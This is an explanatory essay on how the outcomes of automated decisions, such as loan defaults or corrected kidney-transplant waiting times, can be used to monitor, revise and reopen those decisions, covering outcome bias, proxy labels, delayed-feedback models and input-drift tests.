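# Using the outcomes of automated decisions to correct them: monitoring, revision and reopening

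## How the consequences of an automated decision can be used to correct it

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or case, or that an official makes by following the software in practice. Banks decide on loans this way, benefit agencies choose whom to investigate for fraud, hospitals sort patients by urgency, and delivery platforms suspend couriers. Some consequences of a decision are evidence about whether it was right, such as when a borrower repays or stops paying, or when a patient whom the software ranked as low-risk turns out to have sepsis. An organisation that tracks these events can use them to change how the system decides future cases, or to revisit decisions it has already made about people.

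### From data to outcome

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write the usual sequence in a few symbols. X is what the organisation knows about a person when it decides; for a lender, that is mainly the credit history. A statistical model fitted to past cases turns X into a score,

R(X) = E[Y | X],

which is the expected value of the outcome Y among people with data X. If Y equals 1 when a borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, R(X) is a probability of default. The organisation also sets a threshold, t. Anyone with R(X) > t falls into the high-risk category and everyone else into the low-risk one. The category leads to a decision D, such as approval, refusal or a particular interest rate. Y itself appears only afterwards, and in the paper's lending example it is default within two years. Software may carry out every step, or a clerk, nurse or judge may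 see the score and choose. Either way the score changes nobody's outcome until someone acts on it.

A 5% default score describes a group of people with the same data. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) uses the Brier score, a common way of grading predictions, to show why. The Brier score gives a prediction p the penalty (p − y)², where y is 1 if the person defaults and 0 otherwise. If a fraction q of the people with the same data default, the average penalty for predicting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to p² − 2pq + q and is smallest when p = q. The best available prediction for a person is therefore the default rate among people with the same data. A 5% score may still have been exactly right when a borrower who received it defaults.

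The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007, describes banks as setting the threshold, or cut-off score, according to how much risk they are willing to take. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months, so two banks can buy the same score and refuse different people. A run of bad decisions may come from a faulty score or a badly placed threshold. It may also come from using a sound model for the wrong purpose, a risk the Federal Reserve highlights in its guidance on bank models.

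The outcome of a decision is what happens afterwards that bears on whether the decision was right. A label is the record of one case's outcome that someone uses to train or test a model, and it can be wrong. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work by Coombs and colleagues on checking medical-imaging software after hospitals have started using it. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiologist's written report, and the hospital compares that diagnosis with the imaging software's prediction. The outcome is whether the patient had the disease, and the label is the diagnosis the language model extracted, which can be wrong even when the imaging software was right. Labels in lending are closer to the outcome, but a bank that credits a payment to the wrong account can still record a reliable borrower as having defaulted.

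### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

In an invented example, a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its software approves 7,000 and refuses 3,000. Its model predicts that 5% of the approved loans, or 350, will default within twelve months. The 5% is an average, so some approved applicants have a higher predicted risk and some a lower one, but all are within the lender's limit for approval. The lender also has scores for the 3,000 refused applicants, but it can't observe whether they would have defaulted because it made them no loans.

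A year later the lender can compare the actual number of defaults with the expected 350. Bank supervisors have long wanted lenders to do this. Under the FDIC chapter, examiners check that management compares actual with expected performance and acts when a model deteriorates. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another US bank supervisor, announces joint guidance that replaces the standard 2011 text and keeps outcome analysis as part of validating and monitoring a model. The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

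Suppose the count comes to 560, or 8% of the 7,000 loans already made. The lender can refit the model on newer loans, accept less risk, or switch the software off and have staff decide. These changes affect next month's applicants but not the existing loans.

Now suppose the lender finds a second fault while looking for the cause. The software had been reading the yearly income of some self-employed applicants as lower than it was, and 200 of the 3,000 refused applicants would otherwise have passed. Fixing the software helps self-employed people who apply later, but the 200 will still be without a loan unless the lender also reopens their applications.

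### Revision, withdrawal and reopening

Revision means changing the model, rule or threshold used for future decisions. Withdrawal means taking the system out of use, temporarily or permanently. Reopening means reviewing a decision about a particular case, with the power to change it. An organisation can do any one of these without the others.

Kidney transplantation in the United States shows revision without reopening, because the rule was revised about five months before earlier decisions were reopened. A patient can begin to build up waiting time, which strongly affects who receives an organ, once an estimate of kidney function, the eGFR, falls below 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body surface area). The eGFR thus works as a score with a threshold of 20. Some of the equations used to calculate it contained a modifier for patients identified as Black, which could make their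 kidneys look healthier than they were and delay the start of their waiting time. After a professional task force had reviewed the equations, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant policy, prohibited the modifier from 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that the change applied to new registrations but not to Black patients already on the list, who kept the start date that the old equation had given them.

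The OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, the proposal that followed, acknowledged that the network's policy gave these patients no way to regain the lost time. The proposal would have let each hospital decide whether to take part. The final policy, set out in the OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, required hospitals from 5 January 2023 to search their lists for affected patients and backdate their waiting time. More than 21,000 people received such a correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to a study reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* associates the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. That figure comes from comparing transplant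 rates before and after the policy change, so other changes in those years may account for part of it.

The reopening did not reach everyone eligible for it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for a correction, of whom only 109 received one. For 104 the hospital lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. Reopening past decisions requires old records and patients who can still benefit, while a corrected equation can be used for new patients without either.

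The Dutch government stopped a discriminatory fraud check before it corrected the check's past decisions. The student finance agency DUO had used an algorithm to pick out students it suspected of falsely claiming to live away from their parents to get a larger grant. Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports that the system's discriminatory effect became public in June 2023, and the education minister halted the checks at once. This protected new students, but some 10,000 others who had paid fines or returned grants waited until November 2024 for the government to announce refunds. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* reports that students could by then ask for their cases to be reviewed, and that 23 had done so. The minister expected the students to win every such case and chose to refund everyone,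 including some who had cheated, without judging each case again.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and that drivers lost their income from Uber for as long as the deactivation lasted. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says it withdrew the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, years before the fine in August 2026, which it has appealed. Ending the practice protects drivers from then on, and a fine punishes the company, but neither restores what a driver lost in 2020, which would require someone to take up that driver's own case.

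A decision can also be reopened while the automated system stays in use. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app in 2021 and brought a claim of race discrimination over its facial-recognition checks. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Uber Eats reinstated him and settled the claim out of court. In The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*, a company spokesperson defends the check as a safety measure still in use, with human review, and denies that automated face verification was the reason Manjang lost access. His reinstatement doesn't show whether that denial is right, so it remains unclear whether the software needed revising and whether other couriers were still exposed to the same fault.

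An organisation can change how it makes decisions and also correct those it has already made. The UK tax authority did both in autumn 2025, when it changed its checks on child benefit claimants and reinstated payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines this episode.

### Explanation, prior approval and checks on the data

Explaining a decision means giving the person the reasons for it. A refused applicant may learn that two missed payments lowered the score, but the refusal still stands. Manjang, by contrast, got the account back but, as Personnel Today reports, never received a full explanation of how that came about. An explanation can help someone find an error worth challenging, but it is based on what the organisation knew when it decided, and the outcome becomes known only later.

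Human approval also comes before the outcome. An official who signs off a refusal may catch a misread document or a missing page, but adds no information about whether the applicant would have repaid. The official may also sign without reviewing the decision. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, attributes the finding against Uber to the complete absence of human intervention. A commentary on the fine in the National Law Review warns that routinely approving whatever the system recommends is unlikely to satisfy the law either. It lists meaningful intervention, information about the process and an effective chance to contest the decision as separate safeguards, so a company that provides one may still fail to provide the others.

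Engineers often also monitor the data going into a model, because they can do so immediately. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) separates supervised monitoring, which compares predictions with labels, from unsupervised monitoring, which does not use labels. For systems whose outcomes come late or never, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes tracking changes in applicants' characteristics, in how long decisions take, and in how often staff override the software. These signals are warnings that can mislead in either direction, and the lender still needs data on defaults to check whether the 5% was right. If the share of applicants under 25 doubles, the lender will see it within weeks, but the new applicants may repay as reliably as other borrowers. Defaults may also climb after a large local employer closes, even though the application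 forms look the same as before.

### Four questions for the lender

Before the lender can correct anything on the strength of its defaults, it has to answer four questions.

1. Was the decision wrong? The lender expected 350 of its 7,000 borrowers to default, so a default does not by itself make the approval a mistake. Refusals are no easier to judge, since an applicant whom the lender refused at a predicted risk of 20% would have had four chances in five of not defaulting.

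2. Does the lender know the outcome yet? A loan from January has its twelve-month label the following January. In between, the lender decides on another 120,000 applications with the same model, and a low count of defaults after three months may mean only that nine months remain.

3. Will the lender ever know it? In the notation of Raji and colleagues, each person has an outcome Y(d) for every decision d that the organisation might take, and the organisation observes only the one that belongs to the decision it took. The 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid or defaulted if the lender had approved them. It did not, so waiting longer will not produce the missing labels.

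4. Did the decision cause the outcome? A lender that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate also raises the monthly payment, and the higher payment may bring about the very default that the model predicted. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) accordingly draws the decision pipeline as a closed loop, in which the effects of decisions return as data. A default in such a loop counts as a correct prediction in the lender's records, even if the same borrower would have repaid at the lower rate.

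## When a bad outcome shows that a decision was wrong

One of the lender's borrowers stops paying in the eighth month. The lender can't tell from the default alone whether approving the loan was a mistake, because borrowers default after sound decisions as well as faulty ones.

### Errors, poor estimates and bad luck

A decision contains an error of fact when it rests on something untrue about the person. The lender made this kind of error when its software misread the incomes of self-employed applicants. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of systems that decide by predicting people's futures, describes a Dutch case in which an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data. The parents had no way to correct the errors.

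A rule is misapplied when the facts are true but the system departs from the organisation's own policy. If the lender's policy is to refuse anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, but the software still uses last year's limit of 20%, an applicant at 18% gets a loan that the policy forbids.

A badly estimated risk is a fault in the score itself. American courts use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whom to detain before trial. Its developers built it on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues point out that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Thresholds that suit the original data lead courts there to detain too many people.

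In the remaining case, the decision was sound but turned out badly. The lender had the facts right, followed its policy and estimated the risk well, but this borrower was among the 5% who default.

Two borrowers with the same income, debts and credit history apply for a loan on the same morning. The lender gives both a score of 5% and approves both loans. One borrower loses a job in the eighth month and defaults, and the other repays. The lender had the same reasons for both approvals, so either both were right or both were wrong.

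Suppose a clerk approves a loan application without opening the file, which contains a predicted default risk of 40%. The borrower repays, as six in ten such borrowers would. The approval was still a mistake, and the lender would be unwise to let the clerk keep working that way.

In another case, a borrower defaults, and the staff collecting the debt discover that a payslip was forged. The lender may have checked the application as carefully as anyone could expect, so it may not be at fault, but its decision still rested on an error of fact. The payslip was already false when the lender approved the loan, whereas the other borrower lost their job afterwards. A later event can't by itself show that a decision was mistaken when the lender made it, but a later discovery about the facts at that time can.

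### Outcome bias

People who know the outcome of a decision tend to judge the decision by it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for this in five experiments. They gave their subjects all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the probabilities, so the outcome was no further evidence of the decision's quality.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.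 Of the eight students asked afterwards whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but they too had rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

The second experiment examined a possible explanation, that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. The ratings of 41 students fitted this idea for surgery that a physician chose, but not for surgery that the patient chose or for decisions about testing.

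Readers of the medical stories could suspect that the physician knew more than the text revealed, so the third experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. Participants rated decisions on a scale from 30 to −30. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 received an average rating of 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss. The result of the bet also affected ratings when nobody had taken it. Choosing the certain $200 averaged 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

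In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students outright that the physician knew nothing more than they did, and counted ratings only from students who said outcomes should not matter. The bias was smaller but persisted, and it also affected predictions of how competent the physician would be in future.

The fifth experiment used cases in which the outcome conflicted with the quality of the reasoning. Subjects considered letting another student choose between two decks of cards for them, where a red card would pay both the student and the subject $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. A player who draws a black card from the unknown deck has a reason to switch decks, and a player who draws a red one has a reason to stay. Some subjects read about a player who drew black, switched and lost again. Of these, 12 became less willing to let that player choose for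 them and 3 became more willing. Other subjects read about a player who drew red, switched anyway and won again. Of these, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. A gap remained among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so their ratings may reflect a different idea of a good decision more than a failure to apply their own standard. The effect may also depend on the question asked, since *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce a related finding about judgments of how ethical a decision was. None of these experiments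 involved professional reviewers working on real files.

Baron and Hershey accept two uses of an outcome. If reviewers can't see what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the odds looked poor when the decision was made. Outcomes can also improve the probabilities used in a series of similar decisions. Reviewers of automated decisions have less need to guess what was known, because the lender can store the inputs, score and threshold and run the decision again without showing the reviewer the outcome. But the stored file doesn't show whether the inputs were true, and a default can prompt someone to find out.

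### From a bad outcome to a reopened decision

The argument for reopening a decision because it turned out badly has four premises:

1. The outcome was bad.
2. A different decision would have prevented it.
3. A decision that leads to a preventable bad outcome was wrong.
4. An organisation should reopen its wrong decisions.

Whether the outcome was bad depends on how accurate the record is and whose interests count. A correctly recorded default is a loss to the lender, but the loan may have kept the borrower's business running for a useful year.

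It is easy to show that a different decision would have prevented a loan default, since nobody can default on a loan that the lender never made. It is much harder to show this for a patient who dies after software has ranked the case as low priority, because the patient might have died even with immediate treatment.

The case of the two identical borrowers refutes the third premise. The lender could have prevented all 350 expected defaults by refusing everyone, so under that premise every approval that led to a default would have been wrong, even if nothing in the application distinguished that borrower from those who repaid.

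The duty to reopen wrong decisions needs limits. The clerk's careless approval was wrong, but the borrower has repaid, so nothing is left to correct in that case. The clerk's other approvals still deserve review. The law also restricts which decisions an organisation may reopen and on what grounds.

A weaker third premise, that bad outcomes are more common among decisions that contain an error, passes these tests. Suppose that 140 of the 7,000 approved applications overstate the applicant's income, that 20% of those 140 borrowers default, and that 350 borrowers default in all. Then 28 of the 350 defaulted loans (8%) contain the error, compared with 112 of the 6,650 repaid loans (1.7%). A reviewer is therefore almost five times as likely to find an overstated income in the file of a defaulted loan as in the file of a repaid one.

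This gives the lender a good reason to check the defaulted loans, but not to assume that they were mistakes, since 92% of them are free of this error. Four-fifths of the overstated incomes belong to borrowers who repaid, and the lender will miss these unless it also samples repaid loans.

### One default compared with 420

A single default is also weak evidence against the lender's risk estimate. Suppose the lender predicted a 5% risk for a group and wonders whether the true risk is 6%. One default is only 1.2 times as likely at 6% as at 5%, so it should barely change the lender's mind, and one repayment should change it even less.

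The evidence accumulates over many loans. If each of the 7,000 borrowers has a 5% chance of default, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from the expected 350 by chance, is

√(7,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 18.2.

A count between about 314 and 386 is within two standard deviations of the expected 350 and would not be unusual. A count of 420 would be 70 too many, or about 3.8 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone would produce a count that high roughly once in 10,000 such groups. The same data are about 1,000 times as likely if the true risk was 6% as if it was 5%. With only 100 loans, the lender would expect five defaults, and six would be almost no evidence of a higher risk.

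The total can be correct even when the individual scores are wrong. Suppose the model gave half of the borrowers a risk of 2% and the other half 8%, and so predicted 70 defaults in the first half and 280 in the second. If 175 borrowers default in each half, the total is exactly 350, but the scores didn't separate safer borrowers from riskier ones. Lenders therefore need to compare predicted and observed default rates within bands of similar scores, which statisticians call checking calibration.

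When the comparison fails, the lender still has to work out which approvals were wrong. It can estimate the risks again, using only what it knew about each applicant at the time, and see which approved applicants now have a risk above its limit. On the better estimates, approving those applicants was a mistake, even if they repaid their loans.

The figure of 3.8 standard deviations assumes that, given the scores, one borrower's default doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails in a recession, because many borrowers lose their jobs at the same time. If every pair of defaults has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 6,999ρ). A correlation of only 0.001 raises it from 18.2 to about 52, so 420 defaults are only about 1.4 standard deviations above the expected number, which is not very surprising. Adding more loans from the same year hardly helps,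 because those borrowers live through the same economy.

Whether the model was wrong in such a year depends on what the 5% meant. If it was an average over good and bad years, a 6% year is compatible with it. If it was a forecast for that year, it was too low, though perhaps nobody could have done better. Wang and colleagues quote a warning from Upstart, an online lender, that its models may not predict loan performance accurately under adverse economic conditions. A lender that checks every month will also eventually see an alarming count by chance.

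### Choosing the outcome to measure

Predictions can match the recorded outcomes closely and still lead to bad decisions if the organisation has recorded the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score in the 97th percentile or above automatically identified a patient for the extra-care programme, and a score from the 55th to the 96th percentile flagged them for possible enrolment, depending on the doctor's input.

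The software predicted health care costs and treated them as a measure of illness. Because of unequal access to care, less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. Among patients classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

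Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have exposed the problem, because the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost as a measure would have passed a conventional validity check.

The researchers then tried other outcomes. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that they judged each one by how far it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score, and that they offered other organisations free help in removing bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that their corrected algorithm was fairer and more accurate. It adds that they cautioned that the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because they had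 studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish Y*, the outcome that decision makers care about, such as creditworthiness or medical need, from Y, the recorded proxy, such as default or cost. Organisations often use a proxy because the real outcome would take too long to appear, but some versions of Y* can never be observed. The systematic difference between Y* and Y is called outcome measurement error. The paper identifies four other sources of bias in labels, all of which arise when the decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone sees it.

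Engineers usually test a model on cases that they kept out of its training. That works for Y, but no dataset contains Y*, so they have to check indirectly whether Y is a good proxy for it. Guerdan and colleagues recommend several methods. In outcome cross-validation, engineers train a model on one proxy and check whether it also predicts others that experts consider reasonable. A child welfare agency could train on foster care placements and check the scores against hospital admissions. Agreement is encouraging, but it can mislead if the proxies share a flaw. Total costs and avoidable costs, for example, both depend on who gets treated. In a sensitivity analysis, engineers estimate how large the measurement error could be before it overturned a conclusion.

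The Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and others, needs no data. The evaluator supposes that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. A perfect forecast of health costs would still rank ill people low if they couldn't get care. With a perfect forecast of default within twelve months, a lender still wouldn't know who would default in the thirteenth month, or who would repay by falling behind on the rent.

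### Objections to judging people by predicted outcomes

The mismatch between the proxy and the real goal is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and decide accordingly. The other objections are that good predictions may lead to poor interventions, that the people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on, and that social outcomes are hard to predict at all. They also object that error rates differ between groups, that proper appeals use up the promised savings, and that people learn to game the measure. They found evidence for all seven in eight systems, among them Upstart's loan model and COMPAS, which predicts rearrest although courts care about crime. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods produces more arrests for the same conduct, so a rearrest may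 confirm a prediction without being a fair measure of risk.

Johnson and Zhang, whose argument Wang and colleagues summarise, defend prediction by comparing it with the fixed categories that governments otherwise use, such as an income below the poverty line. They argue that the goals behind such categories are often vague, and that agencies seldom test whether the categories achieve them. A system with a stated target at least gives reviewers something to check. Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test their categories too, and that simple formulas often perform about as well as machine learning.

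Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction for problems like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where the decision does not affect the rain and a good forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real case in which the best intervention could be chosen without modelling causes. The umbrella example also leaves out the proxy problem, because rain is what the person deciding cares about. A lender or a court rarely has a direct measure of what it cares about.

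The objections are better supported for some systems than for others. Wang and colleagues describe much of their evidence as partial or circumstantial, and attribute this largely to company secrecy and a lack of research. They also concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 version, they argue instead that it fails on its own terms, and they still place the burden of proof on developers.

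A poor proxy most weakens claims about how well a risk was estimated, because those claims depend on the recorded outcomes. Reviewers can establish an error of fact or a misapplied rule from documents and software records. For example, the lender can prove that its software misread the incomes of 200 self-employed applicants without knowing whether any of them would have repaid.

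## Outcomes that arrive late

The lender can find misread incomes in its files today, but it can't check a twelve-month default forecast until it has twelve months of repayment records.

### The blind period

The blind period is the time between a decision and the moment its outcome is known. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, because a bank often learns of a fraudulent payment only when the customer reports it (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). In medicine it can last months or years. In consumer credit it depends partly on which outcome the lender chooses. This lender has to wait 12 months, and a bank that wants to check a full FICO forecast has to wait 24. Including the time banks need to test and approve new software, Solozobov writes, six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

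In four months the lender decides 40,000 applications and approves about 28,000. If the true default rate is 6% rather than the predicted 5%, those approvals will lead to about 280 more defaults than the lender expects. Most of the borrowers who will default are still paying on time.

### No default yet

Suppose a lender approves 7,000 borrowers in one month and predicts that 5% of them will default within a year. Suppose also that 6% will actually default, and that 30% of those defaults happen by month four. At month four the lender counts 126 defaults, or 1.8%, which is well below the predicted 5% only because most of the defaults have not happened yet.

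The relation is

observed rate = true rate × share matured,

where the share matured is the fraction of the year's defaults that have happened by the time of the count. Dividing 1.8% by 0.3 gives back the 6%. The lender could also adjust the forecast instead of the count. A 5% model implies a rate of 1.5% by month four, or 105 defaults, and 126 is too many.

The early count is still weaker evidence than the final one. By month four the excess is 21 defaults, or about 2 standard deviations, compared with 3.8 standard deviations for the full year. Dividing by 0.3 corrects the average but also magnifies the chance variation in a small count.

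A lender that pools loans of different ages needs the same correction for each age. If it adds these 7,000 four-month-old loans to 7,000 year-old loans that also default at 6%, it has 546 defaults among 14,000 loans, or 3.9%. A fast-growing lender can therefore report a falling default rate even though its loans are no safer. The lender can correct the figure by counting each four-month-old loan as 0.3 of a loan. The denominator is then 7,000 + 2,100 = 9,100, which gives a default rate of 6%.

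The lender has to take the 30% from loans made at least a year ago, and the method assumes that the timing of defaults hasn't changed since then. If the lender has started letting new borrowers skip their first three payments, perhaps only 15% of defaults now happen by month four. With a true rate of 6%, the lender would count 0.9%, divide by 0.3 and get 3%, half the true rate. A wave of early job losses could make the estimate too high instead. A count of 1.8% at month four fits a true rate of 6% with 30% of defaults matured, but it also fits a rate of 5% with 36% matured. The lender can't tell these apart from that one number and has to see how the count changes in later months.

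Solozobov also warns that the outcomes that arrive early may differ in kind from those that arrive later. If customers report large fraudulent payments within days but overlook small ones for months, the early reports are poor evidence of how well the software catches small frauds.

### Delayed-feedback models

Dividing by the share that has matured corrects a rate for a whole group, but retraining a model requires a label for each case, and it is unclear how to label a four-month-old loan that is still in good standing. Online advertisers had this problem with purchases. *Display advertising* (2017) notes that someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product anywhere from a few milliseconds to months later. Gigli and Stella (2024) describe a setting in which only positive outcomes ever arrive as events, because people who decide against buying don't report it.

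In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle proposed using two models to handle purchases that can follow an advertisement by up to a month. One predicts whether a person will ever buy, and the other predicts how long a buyer will take. If much more time has passed than buyers usually need, "no purchase yet" counts as a refusal. If it is too early to tell, the case should hardly count.

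Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, set out the mathematics. Let p be the probability that a person will eventually buy, and s(e) the probability that a buyer takes longer than time e. A person who has not bought by time e is either someone who never will, with probability 1 − p, or a late buyer, with probability p·s(e). The probability that a purchase is still to come is therefore

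p·s(e) / (1 − p + p·s(e)).

For the lender's four-month-old loans, p is 0.06 and s(e) is 0.7, so a loan without a default still has a 4.3% chance of defaulting before the year is out. In training, each of the 6,874 such loans can count as 4.3% of a default and 95.7% of a repayment. That adds 294 expected defaults to the 126 already observed, for the correct total of 420. The engineer doesn't know p and s(e) at the start, so the software begins with a guess, calculates these fractional labels, refits both models to them and repeats until the estimates settle.

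Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which an eventual buyer who has waited a week is as likely to buy in the next hour as one who has just clicked. Yoshikawa and Imai observe that real delays often rise and fall periodically, as they did in Chapelle's own data. Their model estimates the shape of the delay distribution from the data, and it predicted purchases better on a real dataset. The exponential distribution would also fit loans poorly, since a borrower can't be three months behind in the first month.

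Later researchers changed the training method. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) reweights training examples to correct for late purchases that the data wrongly record as refusals. The new method beat the existing one both on stored data and in live advertising. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe the dilemma behind all this work. An advertiser must either wait for reliable labels and train on old behaviour, or retrain at once on wrong labels. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends the problem from whether customers buy to how much they spend.

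All these models need some observed outcomes. A new loan product has none in its first weeks, so organisations use substitutes.

### Tests for changed inputs

The quickest substitute is to compare this month's applications with those on which engineers built the model. Financial firms commonly use the Population Stability Index, or PSI. They divide applicants into groups and add up, over all the groups,

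(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 20%, the PSI for that split is about 0.08. If it rises to 30%, the PSI is about 0.27. Many firms treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change, so a doubling of the share from 10% to 20% would not trigger an alarm. Solozobov calls such thresholds heuristics without known error rates. Another common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last year's applicants had incomes below £25,000 and 55% of this year's do, the statistic is at least 0.15.

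These tests are a reliable way to judge a model only if its accuracy changes when the inputs change, and at no other time. If the additional young applicants repay reliably, the model may be as accurate as before even though its inputs have changed. Accuracy can also fall without a visible change in the inputs if thieves learn to make ordinary-looking purchases, since the record of a £40 supermarket payment can be the same whether the cardholder or a thief made it.

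### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many models give a confidence with each answer. Suppose that a bank's software classifies 1,000 payments as genuine or fraudulent, 600 of them with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. If the confidences are calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, the bank can expect 570 + 280 = 850 correct answers. The next month, the software classifies only 300 of 1,000 payments with 95% confidence and the other 700 with 70%. The estimate falls to 775, so the bank can detect the drop in accuracy before any customer complains.

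*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, proves the identity behind this method. If answers with confidence S are correct with probability S, then the average confidence equals the accuracy. A related method, Average Threshold Confidence, uses labelled cases to set a confidence cut-off so that the share of those cases above it equals their known accuracy. The share of new cases above the same cut-off is then the estimate of their accuracy.

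The proof requires calibration on current cases, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* warns that a score calibrated on one period's labels may not stay calibrated later. Suppose thieves learn to imitate the payments that get 95% confidence, so that the software is right about only 85% of them. In the first month's mix, its accuracy would be 79%, but the estimate would remain 85%. The method helps the lender even less, because the average score of its approved applicants is 5% whether or not they go on to repay. Averaging the scores only reproduces the forecast that the lender wanted to check.

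Newer versions reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that can average the calibrated probabilities from several methods. This combination performed best in most of the scenarios tested, though the paper presents the tool as something that can inform safe deployment, not guarantee it. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that follows gradual changes step by step and has people label selected new cases. The method outperformed several older ones on yearbook portraits spanning decades. It suits photographs, which a person can label in seconds, but not new loans, because nobody knows yet whether they will be repaid.

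### A simulation with card payments

Solozobov tested monitors of this sort on 590,540 online card payments made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and used it to score the payments in five later 30-day windows. Software compared the distribution of the scores, 52 of the inputs, and the model's uncertainty in each window with those in the first. It combined the results with the age and completeness of the labels into one overall score.

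Solozobov added random noise to three inputs in one scenario and combined noise with altered labels in another. In both, the overall score fell clearly below its normal course in all five windows. In a further scenario, Solozobov kept the inputs unchanged and relabelled more and more fraudulent payments as genuine, until the recorded fraud rate in the last window was 0.2%. The overall score stayed on its normal course in all five windows.

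The monitors' readings in that last scenario were identical to those for the undisturbed data because the software calculated them from the inputs and from scores that depend only on the inputs, and neither had changed. The result of zero out of five therefore follows from the design and would have been the same with any dataset. The five out of five also provides little evidence about real fraud, since the added noise pushed the measure of changed inputs far beyond its limit. Relabelling fraud as genuine is also an odd way to simulate clever thieves, because it lowers the recorded fraud rate without changing the payments.

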